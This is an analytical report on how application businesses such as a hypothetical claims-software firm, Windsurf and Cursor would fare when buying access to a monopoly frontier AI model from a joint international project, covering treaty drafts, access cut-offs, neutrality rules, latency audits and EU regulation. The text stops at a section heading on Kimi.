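# Application businesses built on access to a monopoly frontier AI model

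## What a joint project would sell, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models at enormous cost. Far more companies are application businesses, which pay one of these developers to use its model and sell products built on it, such as coding tools or assistants for lawyers. At present, an application business that has a dispute with its supplier can usually switch to another.

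Some researchers and policy groups have proposed that several governments pool frontier AI development in a single joint project and ban everyone else from training models above a certain size. Their main reason is safety, since a developer with no rivals has less reason to rush. The AI companies left outside the project, or excluded firms, would still have staff, customers and products, but could not legally train the models those products run on. The obvious alternative is to buy access from the project. Whether that makes a viable business depends a good deal on what the project is willing to sell and whether it competes with its own customers.

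No such project exists. Seven European countries and the European Commission launched the nearest equivalent, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and the laboratory is due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. But EFAI aims to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese suppliers, so it would add a competitor to the market rather than create a monopoly. Governments are not close to asking for a monopoly either. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that 21 countries and the Commission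 want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, which falls far short of building models together.

### A firm that stops training and starts buying

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, sells claims-handling software to insurers and trains its own frontier model. When the treaty comes into force, Larkfield closes its training operation and needs somebody else's model for its software.

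It probably couldn't go on training in secret for long. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can supply them, so governments would know which companies to watch. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

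Larkfield therefore buys access to the project's model instead of training its own. Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Larkfield now pays the project for inference, usually by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. This charge is the access price. Suppose an insurer pays Larkfield €100 a month for each claims handler who uses the software, and serving that person costs Larkfield €50 in model fees and €20 in hosting and support. Larkfield keeps €30, a gross margin of 30%, from which it must pay its engineers, salespeople and rent. When it had its own model, its biggest expense was training, which it paid for once however many claims came in. Now each additional claim adds to its model fees, at a rate the project sets.

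What Larkfield gets for its money can vary a lot. The simplest access is through an API, which lets Larkfield's software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers. Larkfield writes the instructions and chooses which documents to send, but it has no direct access to the model. Because everything passes through the supplier's machines, the supplier can meter, slow, record or stop Larkfield's use, and can retire the version that Larkfield spent months testing.

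At the next level, the supplier lets Larkfield fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, in this case years of settled claims. The fine-tuned model should be better at claims than the general one, and competitors can't buy it. But it stays on the supplier's computers, and when the supplier withdraws the underlying model, Larkfield has to repeat the fine-tuning.

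Larkfield could also pay for a dedicated copy, which the supplier would run for it alone on reserved machines, perhaps in a data centre that a third company operates. Larkfield's requests would then no longer wait behind other customers'. A decent contract would also fix the version for a year or two and bar the supplier from reading the traffic, but the supplier would still control the copy.

Or Larkfield could get the model's weights and run the model wherever it liked. A supplier might let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or license them only to named firms. With the weights on its own machines, Larkfield no longer has to worry about a price rise or a cut-off, at least until it wants a newer model.

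The kind of access that protects Larkfield best is the kind a project founded on safety grounds would least like to sell. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, points out that nobody can take released weights back, and that others can fine-tune them to get round the built-in safeguards. Fine-tuning on the supplier's own computers raises a milder version of the same worry, because the supplier can inspect the data and test the result.

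### What the proposals offer outside firms

Most proposals for joint projects cover membership, votes and security, but include very little about what the project would sell or to whom. The fullest text is the plain-English draft treaty that the philosopher William MacAskill appended to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the body "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation whose members invested in the system and also paid charges to use it. He presents the draft as unfinished work that he doesn't plan to pursue, and in a footnote to another version, Forethought's *An international project to develop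 AGI*, he says he has grown more hesitant about the idea. The draft is still the only one of these proposals detailed enough to test against Larkfield's position.

Members would first agree to a ban on training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training, unless the project approves. At full use, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about four months to reach that limit. To win approval, a developer would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The project could move the threshold as algorithms improve.

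This is looser than the summary at the start of the same document, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. MacAskill explains the exception in a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He worries about AI that speeds up AI research, and he would give the project a monopoly only on training that is above the threshold and also aims at that ability or at something catastrophic, such as engineered pathogens. Outside companies could keep doing advanced research and making money from it. A firm with a large model for cancer screening would presumably get its permit.

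A model that reads claim files for Larkfield need not be able to design chips. But general models tend to be good at many things at once, and programming, which sells well, is close to the skill MacAskill wants to restrict. He is unsure the restriction would work, because a third party might fine-tune a permitted model until it could do prohibited things. For that reason, a cautious regulator could refuse the permit, and a cautious project could decide not to offer fine-tuning.

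If Larkfield gets no permit, it becomes a customer, and the draft gives little detail on customers' terms. It lists the right to buy API access as a benefit for countries, not firms. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that have kept to the training limit and have not attacked members, may buy access to the models that the project has chosen to open. Member countries get the same and more. A country that loses its standing is shut out of all AI-related trade, and so are its companies, however well they have behaved. MacAskill promises countries in good standing "cheap restricted API access" in the body of his note, but the treaty text omits the word "cheap". It sets no price, pricing formula, service standard or notice period, and it has no rule on whether two customers must get the same terms.

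The draft suggests that the United States would fill these gaps. Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States holds 52%. Certain major decisions, including when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. The body of the note also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, though the treaty text does not. Access prices are not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority could set them, and the United States has that majority by itself. It would also collect the largest share of the profits, since members earn in proportion to what they invest. An American government might still keep prices low to help American application businesses, but nothing in the text obliges it to.

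Companies may also buy non-voting equity, which gives them a share of the profit. For Larkfield, this is a weak hedge against overcharging. With a 0.1% stake, it would get back a tenth of a cent for every dollar the project overcharged it.

The clause on who does the work could matter most to Larkfield. The project would contract development out to one or more companies instead of building its own models, and MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The project would own the resulting models, but by a two-thirds vote it could pass the intellectual property, and with it the right to commercialise, to "a private company or companies". The US and the eight other founding members together hold 67% of the equity, just enough to carry that vote. The margin might be wider, because MacAskill leaves open what happens to the votes on shares that companies buy. If those votes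 lapsed, and companies bought all of the 23% on offer to newcomers, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, slightly more than two-thirds. It could then hand over the commercial rights on its own, unless the final treaty kept the requirement for the founders' separate consent.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much stricter arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute cap. Signatory states would make cloud providers block everyone else's large runs. Makers of narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could carry on as before. Larkfield could not rely on this exemption, even though claims handling is similar to fraud detection, because software that reads letters and drafts arguments about policy wording needs a general model. The consortium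 would also lower the cap as algorithms improved.

It isn't clear that MAGIC would have anything to sell to an application business. It would start by rebuilding existing capabilities in a safer form, and would stop if it could not show that the result was safe. Its first products would be scientific findings, such as medical advances, which cost almost nothing to share among member states. General-purpose systems would come later, if at all, and for that stage Hausenloy and colleagues discuss how states should divide the gains but not how companies might buy access. They also want sensitive systems physically cut off from outside networks. An API needs a connection, so the consortium would have to move a model somewhere less secure before it could sell even API access, the simplest kind.

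The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* presents a similar obstacle. It proposes a tiered treaty in which signatories would allow very high-risk AI to be developed and run only inside an international joint laboratory. Because the AI could not run anywhere else, the laboratory could not sell the weights or a dedicated copy on outside premises. It could sell remote access at most.

Other designers do expect to sell products and services. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost of a European laboratory at €30–35 billion over its first three years and relies on licensing technology and renting out computing capacity for part of the money. A project that needs revenue is less likely to turn customers away, but more likely to charge them as much as they can pay. Under the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* plan, the lab would earn income by licensing backend services and intellectual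 property. AI companies that contribute staff and technology would receive revenue shares, long-term procurement agreements and access to the lab's most advanced systems. Larkfield would do well to join this lab early, because a rival that joined would get better terms than a company that was only a customer.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson come closest to treating access as a problem in its own right, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argue that competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would lack this push, so the rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI, possibly at monopoly prices. They argue from incentives and don't estimate how high the prices might go. Their argument is about a Western project under heavy American influence, though it would apply to most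 monopolies.

Hadshar and Davidson do suggest remedies. A single project could let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell API access to them, or it could do only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, and leave the rest to private firms. If one developer pulls far ahead of its rivals, they suggest requiring it to offer cheap API access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Applied to a joint project, the duty to sell weights would give Larkfield a model of its own, some way behind the frontier, on which nobody could raise the price. That is the closest any of these proposals comes to a guarantee. But Hadshar and Davidson don't put much trust in such rules. Without competitors to lose business to, a monopoly would sell access because a policy required it to, and governments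 can change policies.

### Who else sells the finished product

Larkfield's prospects also depend on who else is selling claims software, and a joint project could leave that market in three quite different states.

The project might sell only access to the model. Larkfield would then compete with other application businesses that buy the same access. The project would earn more when any of them did well, so it would have no reason to favor one product over another, though it could still charge too much. Governments could require this arrangement in the founding treaty through structural separation, a rule that bars the owner of a shared input from selling finished goods.

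The project might also sell its own products. Economists call this vertical integration, where one firm supplies an input and also sells what it makes with that input. The people who built the model may well build the best claims software, which would benefit insurers. But Larkfield would be buying its most important input from its strongest competitor, and any customer it lost might go to the project. That gives the project a motive for foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by refusing to supply them, charging them high prices or giving them poor service.

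Alternatively, the contractor might sell the products. This case is the easiest to overlook, and MacAskill's draft leads towards it. All three of the companies he names already sell finished products to the public and to businesses, and nothing in his treaty text would make the winning bidder give them up. The contractor's staff would know months ahead what the next model could do, and might run the API that received Larkfield's requests. Meanwhile, the project could truthfully say that it sold no products. If the treaty contained a non-discrimination rule, requiring a seller to offer similar customers the same price, quality and terms, the rule might not cover the contractor if it had been written for the project alone.

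The vote on commercial rights could decide whether there is competition in resale. Giving the rights to a single company would turn a public monopoly into a private one. If five or six companies held them, the result would be something like the competition that Hadshar and Davidson hope for, and Larkfield could again shop around for everything except the underlying model.

### Four ways to harm a dependent firm

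Refusal is the bluntest. The supplier won't sell, sells to others but not to Larkfield, or stops selling. The reason need not be commercial. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a few actors increasingly decide who may use frontier models, and on what terms, as a matter of national security. A joint project would put governments in charge of those decisions from the start. Under MacAskill's draft, they could refuse without rejecting any application, by never opening access to the newest model.

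Pricing can have the same effect more slowly. In the earlier example, Larkfield charges €100 for a subscription and spends €50 on model fees and €20 on hosting and support. Now the project launches its own claims software at €75 and raises Larkfield's access price to €60. If Larkfield matches the €75, it has €15 left to cover the €20 of hosting and support, so it loses €5 per user. The project hasn't refused anyone access, and its customers pay less than before. This is a margin squeeze: the gap between the access price and the retail price has become too small for a rival as efficient as the project's own product team to cover its costs.

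Worse service is harder to detect. Larkfield might get answers a second late, run out of its monthly allowance in the last week, or receive a new version three months after the project's own software does. Each problem can have an innocent explanation, such as a chip shortage. A non-discrimination rule helps only if it covers the supplier's own products and someone outside can measure the service those products get, which Larkfield cannot do.

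The supplier could also copy Larkfield's product. A supplier that handles all of Larkfield's requests can learn which features insurers use, how often, and where the model fails them. Even without reading the requests, it could tell from token counts that a claims company had tripled its business since spring. A contract can forbid the supplier to train on a customer's data, but the supplier would still know that claims handling is profitable. Fine-tuning increases the risk because, to get a better model, Larkfield has to upload its settled claims, which are the asset a competitor would most like to have.

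## Windsurf and the withdrawal of access to Claude

In June 2025, Anthropic told Windsurf, which makes software that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions, that it would cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Windsurf had less than a week to prepare. Unlike Larkfield, it could turn to other developers' models, but it still lost some users. Researchers have since proposed rules against this kind of treatment, and the Windsurf case is a fair test of whether they would work.

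According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), Windsurf offered a tool for semiconductor workloads in 2021 and had subscriptions worth $100 million a year in April 2025. Its customers could choose from several developers' models, but Windsurf recommended Claude. *Windsurf enables collaborative software development agents with Claude*, a customer story on Anthropic's website, reports that Windsurf had more than 800,000 active users and processed over 100 million tokens a minute. Claude did some of the reasoning and planning in Cascade, Windsurf's core assistant.

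### Less than a week's notice

Windsurf's trouble began in April, when OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, entered talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May Bloomberg reported that the two companies had a deal. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a big announcement for the next day, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, but none came. Soon afterwards Anthropic released Claude 4. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) reports that the coding tools Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin could offer the new models directly from launch day, but Windsurf could not.

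Then Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling Windsurf for its older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf wrote in its public reply, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, that it had always been willing to pay. It had some Claude capacity through other hosting companies, but not enough, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter as a stopgap. Users on the free plan lost direct access to Claude but could still use it by connecting their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf. Developers complained that this cost more and was inconvenient.

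Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI did not own Windsurf at the time and never acquired it. Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it stood to gain from a weaker Windsurf whatever its reasons were.

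The damage is hard to measure. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that some frustrated users left for competing products, but nobody has published a count. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Windsurf's sales were running at $82 million a year in mid-July. That is 18% below the April figure, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing, and Windsurf's revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter.

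Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through in July. According to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025), this was largely over how much access Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, would get to Windsurf's technology. On 11 July, Google hired Mohan and other senior staff as part of a $2.4 billion licensing deal. Three days later Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic's decision may have added to Windsurf's problems, but it doesn't explain why the company broke up.

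Windsurf regained direct access to Claude soon after Cognition agreed to buy it. On 16 July, two days after the purchase was announced, Windsurf told its paying users that they all had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Free users still needed their own accounts. In a video quoted in VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*, Jeff Wang, the new chief executive, said the company was "friends with Anthropic again". The interruption had lasted about six weeks. Its end is more simply explained by Anthropic having no objection to Cognition, whose own product already ran on Claude, than by Anthropic finding spare capacity that same week. Kaplan had said the reported OpenAI deal was the main reason for cutting off access.

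### Blocking a customer's customer

In January 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had been using it through Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a memo, obtained by the journalist Kylie Robison, in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to "all its major competitors". Wu expected lower productivity, but Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* adds that he also expected a push to build xAI's own coding models.

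Cursor remained a customer, but it could no longer resell Claude to whomever it liked. A joint project could restrict Larkfield's sales in the same way, for instance by refusing requests from insurers in a country that had broken the treaty.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to block xAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarises a report in The Information that xAI had spent months training its coding models on Claude's answers, and continued through personal accounts and an intermediary after the block. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of one model's ability to another without access to the first model's weights.

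OpenAI acted on a similar worry in August 2026, after SpaceX, which now owns xAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the maximum notice of 76 days. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models during that period, but it had about ten weeks longer than Windsurf to prepare.

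Anthropic kept supplying Cursor even though a competing developer now owned it. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, suggests in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computing capacity. This is a plausible guess about Anthropic's motives. Larkfield would have nothing comparable to offer a joint project.

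### A duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan respond to the Windsurf case with a draft American statute. They model its main clause on the Communications Act of 1934, which bars telephone companies from discriminating unreasonably between customers. The clause would bar an AI developer from unjustly or unreasonably favouring one of several "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability or choice of model versions. This duty would extend to customers that the developer owns, invests in or has a partnership with. Developers could still charge more for a faster service, as long as the price tiers did not disguise discrimination.

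The draft also bans several practices outright. A developer could not bundle its model with a product that the model doesn't need, or charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once. It could not give its affiliates priority when computing capacity ran short. It could not use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. This ban would help Larkfield if it had to upload its settled claims for fine-tuning. The developer also could not require a customer to accept any of the banned practices as a condition of access.

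Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on quality, priority and refusing service. The exceptions cover companies controlled by foreign adversaries and those on government sanctions, export-control or security lists. A developer could also refuse service to comply with the law, to stop fraudulent, malicious or illegal use, or to deal with a security incident.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe this would have stopped Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access, and most of the facts support them. Windsurf and Cursor sold similar products to similar customers, but only Cursor could offer Claude 4 directly at launch, and the draft explicitly mentions the availability of versions. None of its exceptions covers a shortage of chips or a customer's pending sale to a competitor. But the draft doesn't define "similarly situated". Anthropic's lawyers would argue that a company about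 to join OpenAI is in a different situation from one that isn't, and a judge might well agree.

Claude Code exposes another gap. Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover a developer's own uses of its model, but their legal text refers to "customers" that the developer owns or operates. Claude Code is part of Anthropic and doesn't buy anything, so it isn't a customer. A broader phrase about undue preference to any "person" might cover it. Since a developer's in-house product is the most likely reason for it to discriminate, the statute should mention in-house products explicitly.

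Windsurf's larger difficulty would have been lack of time, since it lost its access to Claude, its buyer and its chief executive in under six weeks. The draft has no minimum notice period and no procedure for an emergency order. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement, perhaps by the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, for later drafting. A company with five days' warning needs an authority that can order access to continue while the dispute is resolved.

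### Timing the answers

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, are more concerned with harm that no supplier would announce, such as slower answers or delayed features. They propose three duties for developers that have become gatekeepers. A gatekeeper could not give its own products materially better service than comparable outsiders get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to offer similar buyers the same terms, with quick resolution of disputes. It would also have to keep records that show whether it steers business towards itself when its model chooses tools or services for users.

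To check the service, an auditor would repeatedly measure response times, errors and refusals for exceeding a quota, both in the developer's own product and in outside customers' API access. Each comparison would use the same region, load, price tier and kind of request. An average can hide a minority of very slow answers, so the auditor would also look at the 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of requests finish. The auditor would flag a gap of more than 15% in those times or in the refusal rate over a rolling seven-day window, unless the developer had documented an objective reason for it. These checks don't require the model's weights or users' private data.

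Suppose the joint project sells its own claims software, and 95% of that product's requests finish within 2.0 seconds. If the same share of Larkfield's requests takes up to 2.4 seconds, the gap is 20%, and the auditor flags it because it exceeds the 15% threshold. At 2.2 seconds, Larkfield's figure passes. Besanson and Celani offer 15% only as an example and don't derive it. A supplier that knew the threshold could keep its rivals 14% slower for years without being flagged.

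Refusals are harder to judge because they are rare. If the project refused 100 of 10,000 test requests from its own product and 120 of 10,000 from Larkfield's account, the gap would again be 20%. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the auditor would need several times as many tests to be confident.

The audit would have done little for Windsurf, because the supplier had announced the cut-off and no measurement was needed to detect it. If the auditor tested a typical outside account, it would have found Cursor and the others well served. If it counted Windsurf's rejected requests, it would have raised a flag, but the seven-day window is longer than the notice Windsurf got. The duty to offer similar buyers the same terms would have helped more, particularly since Besanson and Celani would let a regulator impose interim measures once it detected discrimination.

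Anthropic probably would not have counted as a gatekeeper, though. Besanson and Celani would designate a developer only if many products depended on it, its model kept a lasting lead over close substitutes, and it competed with its own customers. Anthropic clearly competed with Windsurf, but it had 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, according to an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Windsurf was also telling its users that Gemini was a strong alternative, which would have made it hard to argue to a regulator that Claude had no close substitute.

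### What suppliers can say for themselves

A developer that runs short of chips has to limit someone's access, and it makes sense to favor the customers it expects to have next year. Windsurf was also a very heavy user. But a shortage doesn't explain why Windsurf lost nearly all its access while its competitors got the newest models. Anthropic could have cut every customer's access by the same percentage, which a neutrality rule would allow. It could also have sold guaranteed capacity at a higher price to anyone who wanted it, and Windsurf was offering to pay.

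Suppliers have a better argument for choosing their own customers. Most businesses may refuse to sell to a competitor, and American courts seldom force them to. Distillation gives AI developers an unusually good reason to refuse, because a competitor may use the answers it buys to train a substitute. Ramzanali and Rajan's exceptions don't clearly cover distillation, because they allow a developer to act against illegal activity, and training on another model's answers may be only a breach of contract. A workable statute would let a supplier cut off a customer if it could show that the customer was distilling its model. Kaplan's reasons for cutting off Windsurf did not include misuse of Claude.

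An in-house product can also be faster for legitimate reasons. Besanson and Celani mention that it may run closer to the model's servers, share stored results with them and pass data through fewer systems. They would have the auditor adjust for location and network layout, then examine any remaining gap. However, the adjustment could hide a real disadvantage. If the project's claims software ran in the same building as the model and Larkfield could not rent space there, an audit that subtracted the effect of distance would miss the problem. The adjustment would be fair only if the project offered Larkfield the same space on the same terms.

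Finally, suppliers can argue that competition protects customers better than regulators do. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, so even the leader can lose customers quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary monopolists can still do lasting harm, because a start-up may not survive the months in which it can't get the best model. The Windsurf case partly supports both arguments. Windsurf had a substitute on sale within days, but some users still left because they wanted Claude. As long as there are several strong suppliers, a decent notice period and a ban on exploiting customers' data would probably prevent much of the harm and be less intrusive than a general duty of equal treatment.

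### Brussels leaves its list alone

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already regulates companies that control access to a market. It imposes duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including duties not to favour their own services in certain ways. Many respondents to a public consultation wanted the Commission to apply the DMA fully to AI.

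The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), sent to the Council on 28 April, concluded that the DMA "is fit for purpose" for now, and the Commission decided not to amend it. At that date, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among the seven gatekeepers, and none of the 23 designated services was a model API. The Commission said it would monitor AI as a priority, assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, and consider using its existing powers to update gatekeepers' obligations. The accompanying questions and answers, *DMA Review*, list gatekeepers' favouring of their own AI services among the Commission's concerns.

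That allows for action later, but designating a chatbot as a virtual assistant may not help an application business much. A virtual assistant is a product that people talk to, so the designation would not obviously give any rights to a company that buys the underlying model through an API.

Other European rules also don't address the problem Windsurf faced. The EU brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act in August 2026, but the new duties concern risks to the public, such as illegal content (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

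Ordinary competition law still applies, but enforcement is slow. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case over Meta's policy of keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. In April 2026 it was still issuing charges about possible interim measures. A company in Windsurf's position could have gone out of business by then.

### With nowhere else to go

A joint project would remove most of the options that kept Windsurf in business. There would be no competing model to promote, as Windsurf promoted Gemini. Other companies could host the model only if the project licensed it to them, and customers could bring their own accounts only if the project sold to them directly. A new owner might help, as it did for Windsurf, but whoever ran the project would have an informal veto over who could buy Larkfield.

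Longer notice would also be less useful to Larkfield than to Cursor. Cursor could use its 76 days to move people to other models, while Larkfield could only use that time to find its staff new jobs or fall back on whatever weaker model the treaty still allowed. Larkfield needs a right to continued supply, at least until an independent body has heard the dispute.

Neither proposal quite provides that. A project could withhold its newest model from every outside company, or double the price for all of them, and still treat them equally. If it sold no finished products, it would also have no in-house service to favour. A treaty would have to add a duty to supply and some limit on price.

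Besanson and Celani's test for a gatekeeper would also fail to cover a joint project that sold only access. The project would meet the criteria of dependence and lack of substitutes, but it would be exempt from all three duties because it would not compete with its customers. Its member governments could still cut a company off for political reasons. The audit would also have to cover any applications that the project's contractor sold.

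Some of the suppliers' arguments would be weaker. A body with a legal monopoly can't easily claim a private company's freedom to pick its customers, and competition can't discipline a supplier when the treaty forbids competitors. The shortage argument would be stronger, since everyone's demand would fall on one supplier. The project would still worry about distillation, because companies could use its model's answers to get round the training ban, though it would have no sales to lose to a rival developer. A regulator should probably let it cut off a company caught doing this.

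The security exception would need the most rewriting. Ramzanali and Rajan would let a developer refuse anyone on a government list of security risks, which is reasonable when the developer doesn't write the list. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States would have a majority in the project and also write its own list. Larkfield would need a court or arbitration panel outside the project that could review its listing within days and preserve its access to the model in the meantime.

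## Cursor and competition from its own supplier

Cursor kept its access to Claude, unlike Windsurf, but faced competition from Anthropic, its main supplier. Anthropic's Claude Code was outselling Cursor a year after Claude Code launched. Cursor responded by training its own model on top of an open-weight Chinese one, then sold itself to SpaceX for $60 billion. It escaped its dependence on Anthropic about as well as any application business has, but a joint project would close off much of that route.

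### The customer and its competitor

Four MIT classmates founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022. Their product was a version of Microsoft's open-source code editor with an AI model built in. Sulat's blog post *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* traces Cursor's annualised revenue from $1 million in December 2023 to $100 million in January 2025 and $2 billion in February 2026. Sacra, which sells research to investors, estimates $4 billion for May 2026. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is higher than the past year's revenue. 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Cursor took in about $770 million in the financial year to January 2026, up from $32 million the year before.

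A good deal of that money went to Anthropic. Cursor is often said to have once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That figure comes from one unnamed employee quoted in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile (Goel and Rollet, 2026), and it looks too high. In January 2025, Cursor's sales were running at $100 million a year, and Anthropic has put its own at about $1 billion. Even if Cursor had spent every dollar on Claude, it would have provided only about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. The employee may have meant only Anthropic's revenue from coding companies, or a short period early on. Cursor was still a big customer, and a second employee said that each company realised it needed the other.

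Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. According to an unnamed source in Goel and Rollet's article, Anthropic executives had privately told Cursor's beforehand that they saw it mainly as research and had no big commercial plans for it. They may well have believed this. But by February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's, a comparison that Goel and Rollet credit to Bloomberg. Some developers were posting that they had cancelled Cursor and switched.

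Anthropic could compete with Cursor without spying on it. *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (祝, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost, points out that a model developer knows what its next model will be able to do before its customers do. *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a Forbes article, reports that Cursor's employees tried Anthropic's new Opus 4.5 over the 2025 holidays and found that developers no longer had to review every line it wrote. Developers could hand over a whole feature and come back when it was finished, so they did less editing and a code editor was worth less to them.

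On 5 January 2026 Cursor's staff returned to a company meeting with a slide deck titled "War Time". Michael Truell, the chief executive, told them that the company had to build its own model. Executives were already nervous about relying on Anthropic because of what had happened to Windsurf. They compared Cursor's prices with those of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and met their largest customers to reassure them.

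### A flat price and a metered cost

Newcomer reported that Cursor had negative gross margins when the company had about 150 employees, in an industry where 70% to 80% is normal. The Information later reported a gross margin of −23% for the quarter to January 2026, which means Cursor spent $123 serving customers for every $100 they paid, before research and sales costs.

Even that figure excludes free users. Including them brings the margin to about −31%, according to 祝. The Information notes that some start-ups count part of their inference bill as marketing, which improves the gross margin without changing the overall loss. The margins of two AI companies are therefore comparable only if both account for free users the same way.

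A simple monthly account shows how a popular product can lose money like this. Suppose Cursor sells an unlimited plan for $20 a month and sends every request to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each subscriber uses ten tokens of input for every token of output. *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* gives GPT-5.4's list price as $2.50 per million tokens of input (the text the model reads) and $15 per million tokens of output (the text it writes). The last two columns repeat the calculation for Composer 2.5, a model Cursor later trained itself, at its list price of $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output.

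| Tokens used in a month | GPT-5.4 fees | Left from $20 | Composer 2.5 fees | Left from $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million in, 0.2 million out | $8.00 | $12.00 | $1.50 | $18.50 |
| 10 million in, 1 million out | $40.00 | −$20.00 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| 20 million in, 2 million out | $80.00 | −$60.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 |

With 80 subscribers in the top row and 20 in the bottom row, Cursor collects $2,000 and pays OpenAI $2,240, a gross margin of −12%. If the 20 heavy users double their use, the bill rises to $3,840 and the margin falls to −92%, even though revenue hasn't changed. An ordinary software company doesn't have this problem, because its heaviest users cost it very little more than the rest.

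Cursor's real accounts are more complicated, because suppliers charge less for text that the model has recently processed and Cursor sells plans costing up to $200 a month. A company can also cap usage or charge extra for it. Both are harder to do when the supplier sells a competing tool, because Anthropic only has to cover the cost of running Claude, while Cursor has to pay Anthropic's price for it. The difference could amount to a margin squeeze, though the public figures don't show whether it did.

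By April 2026 Cursor was making a slight gross profit. Sacra credits Cursor's own Composer models and its sending more requests to cheaper models. Devtake reports that TechCrunch's sources said sales to businesses had become profitable but Cursor was still losing money on individual developers.

### Further training on Kimi

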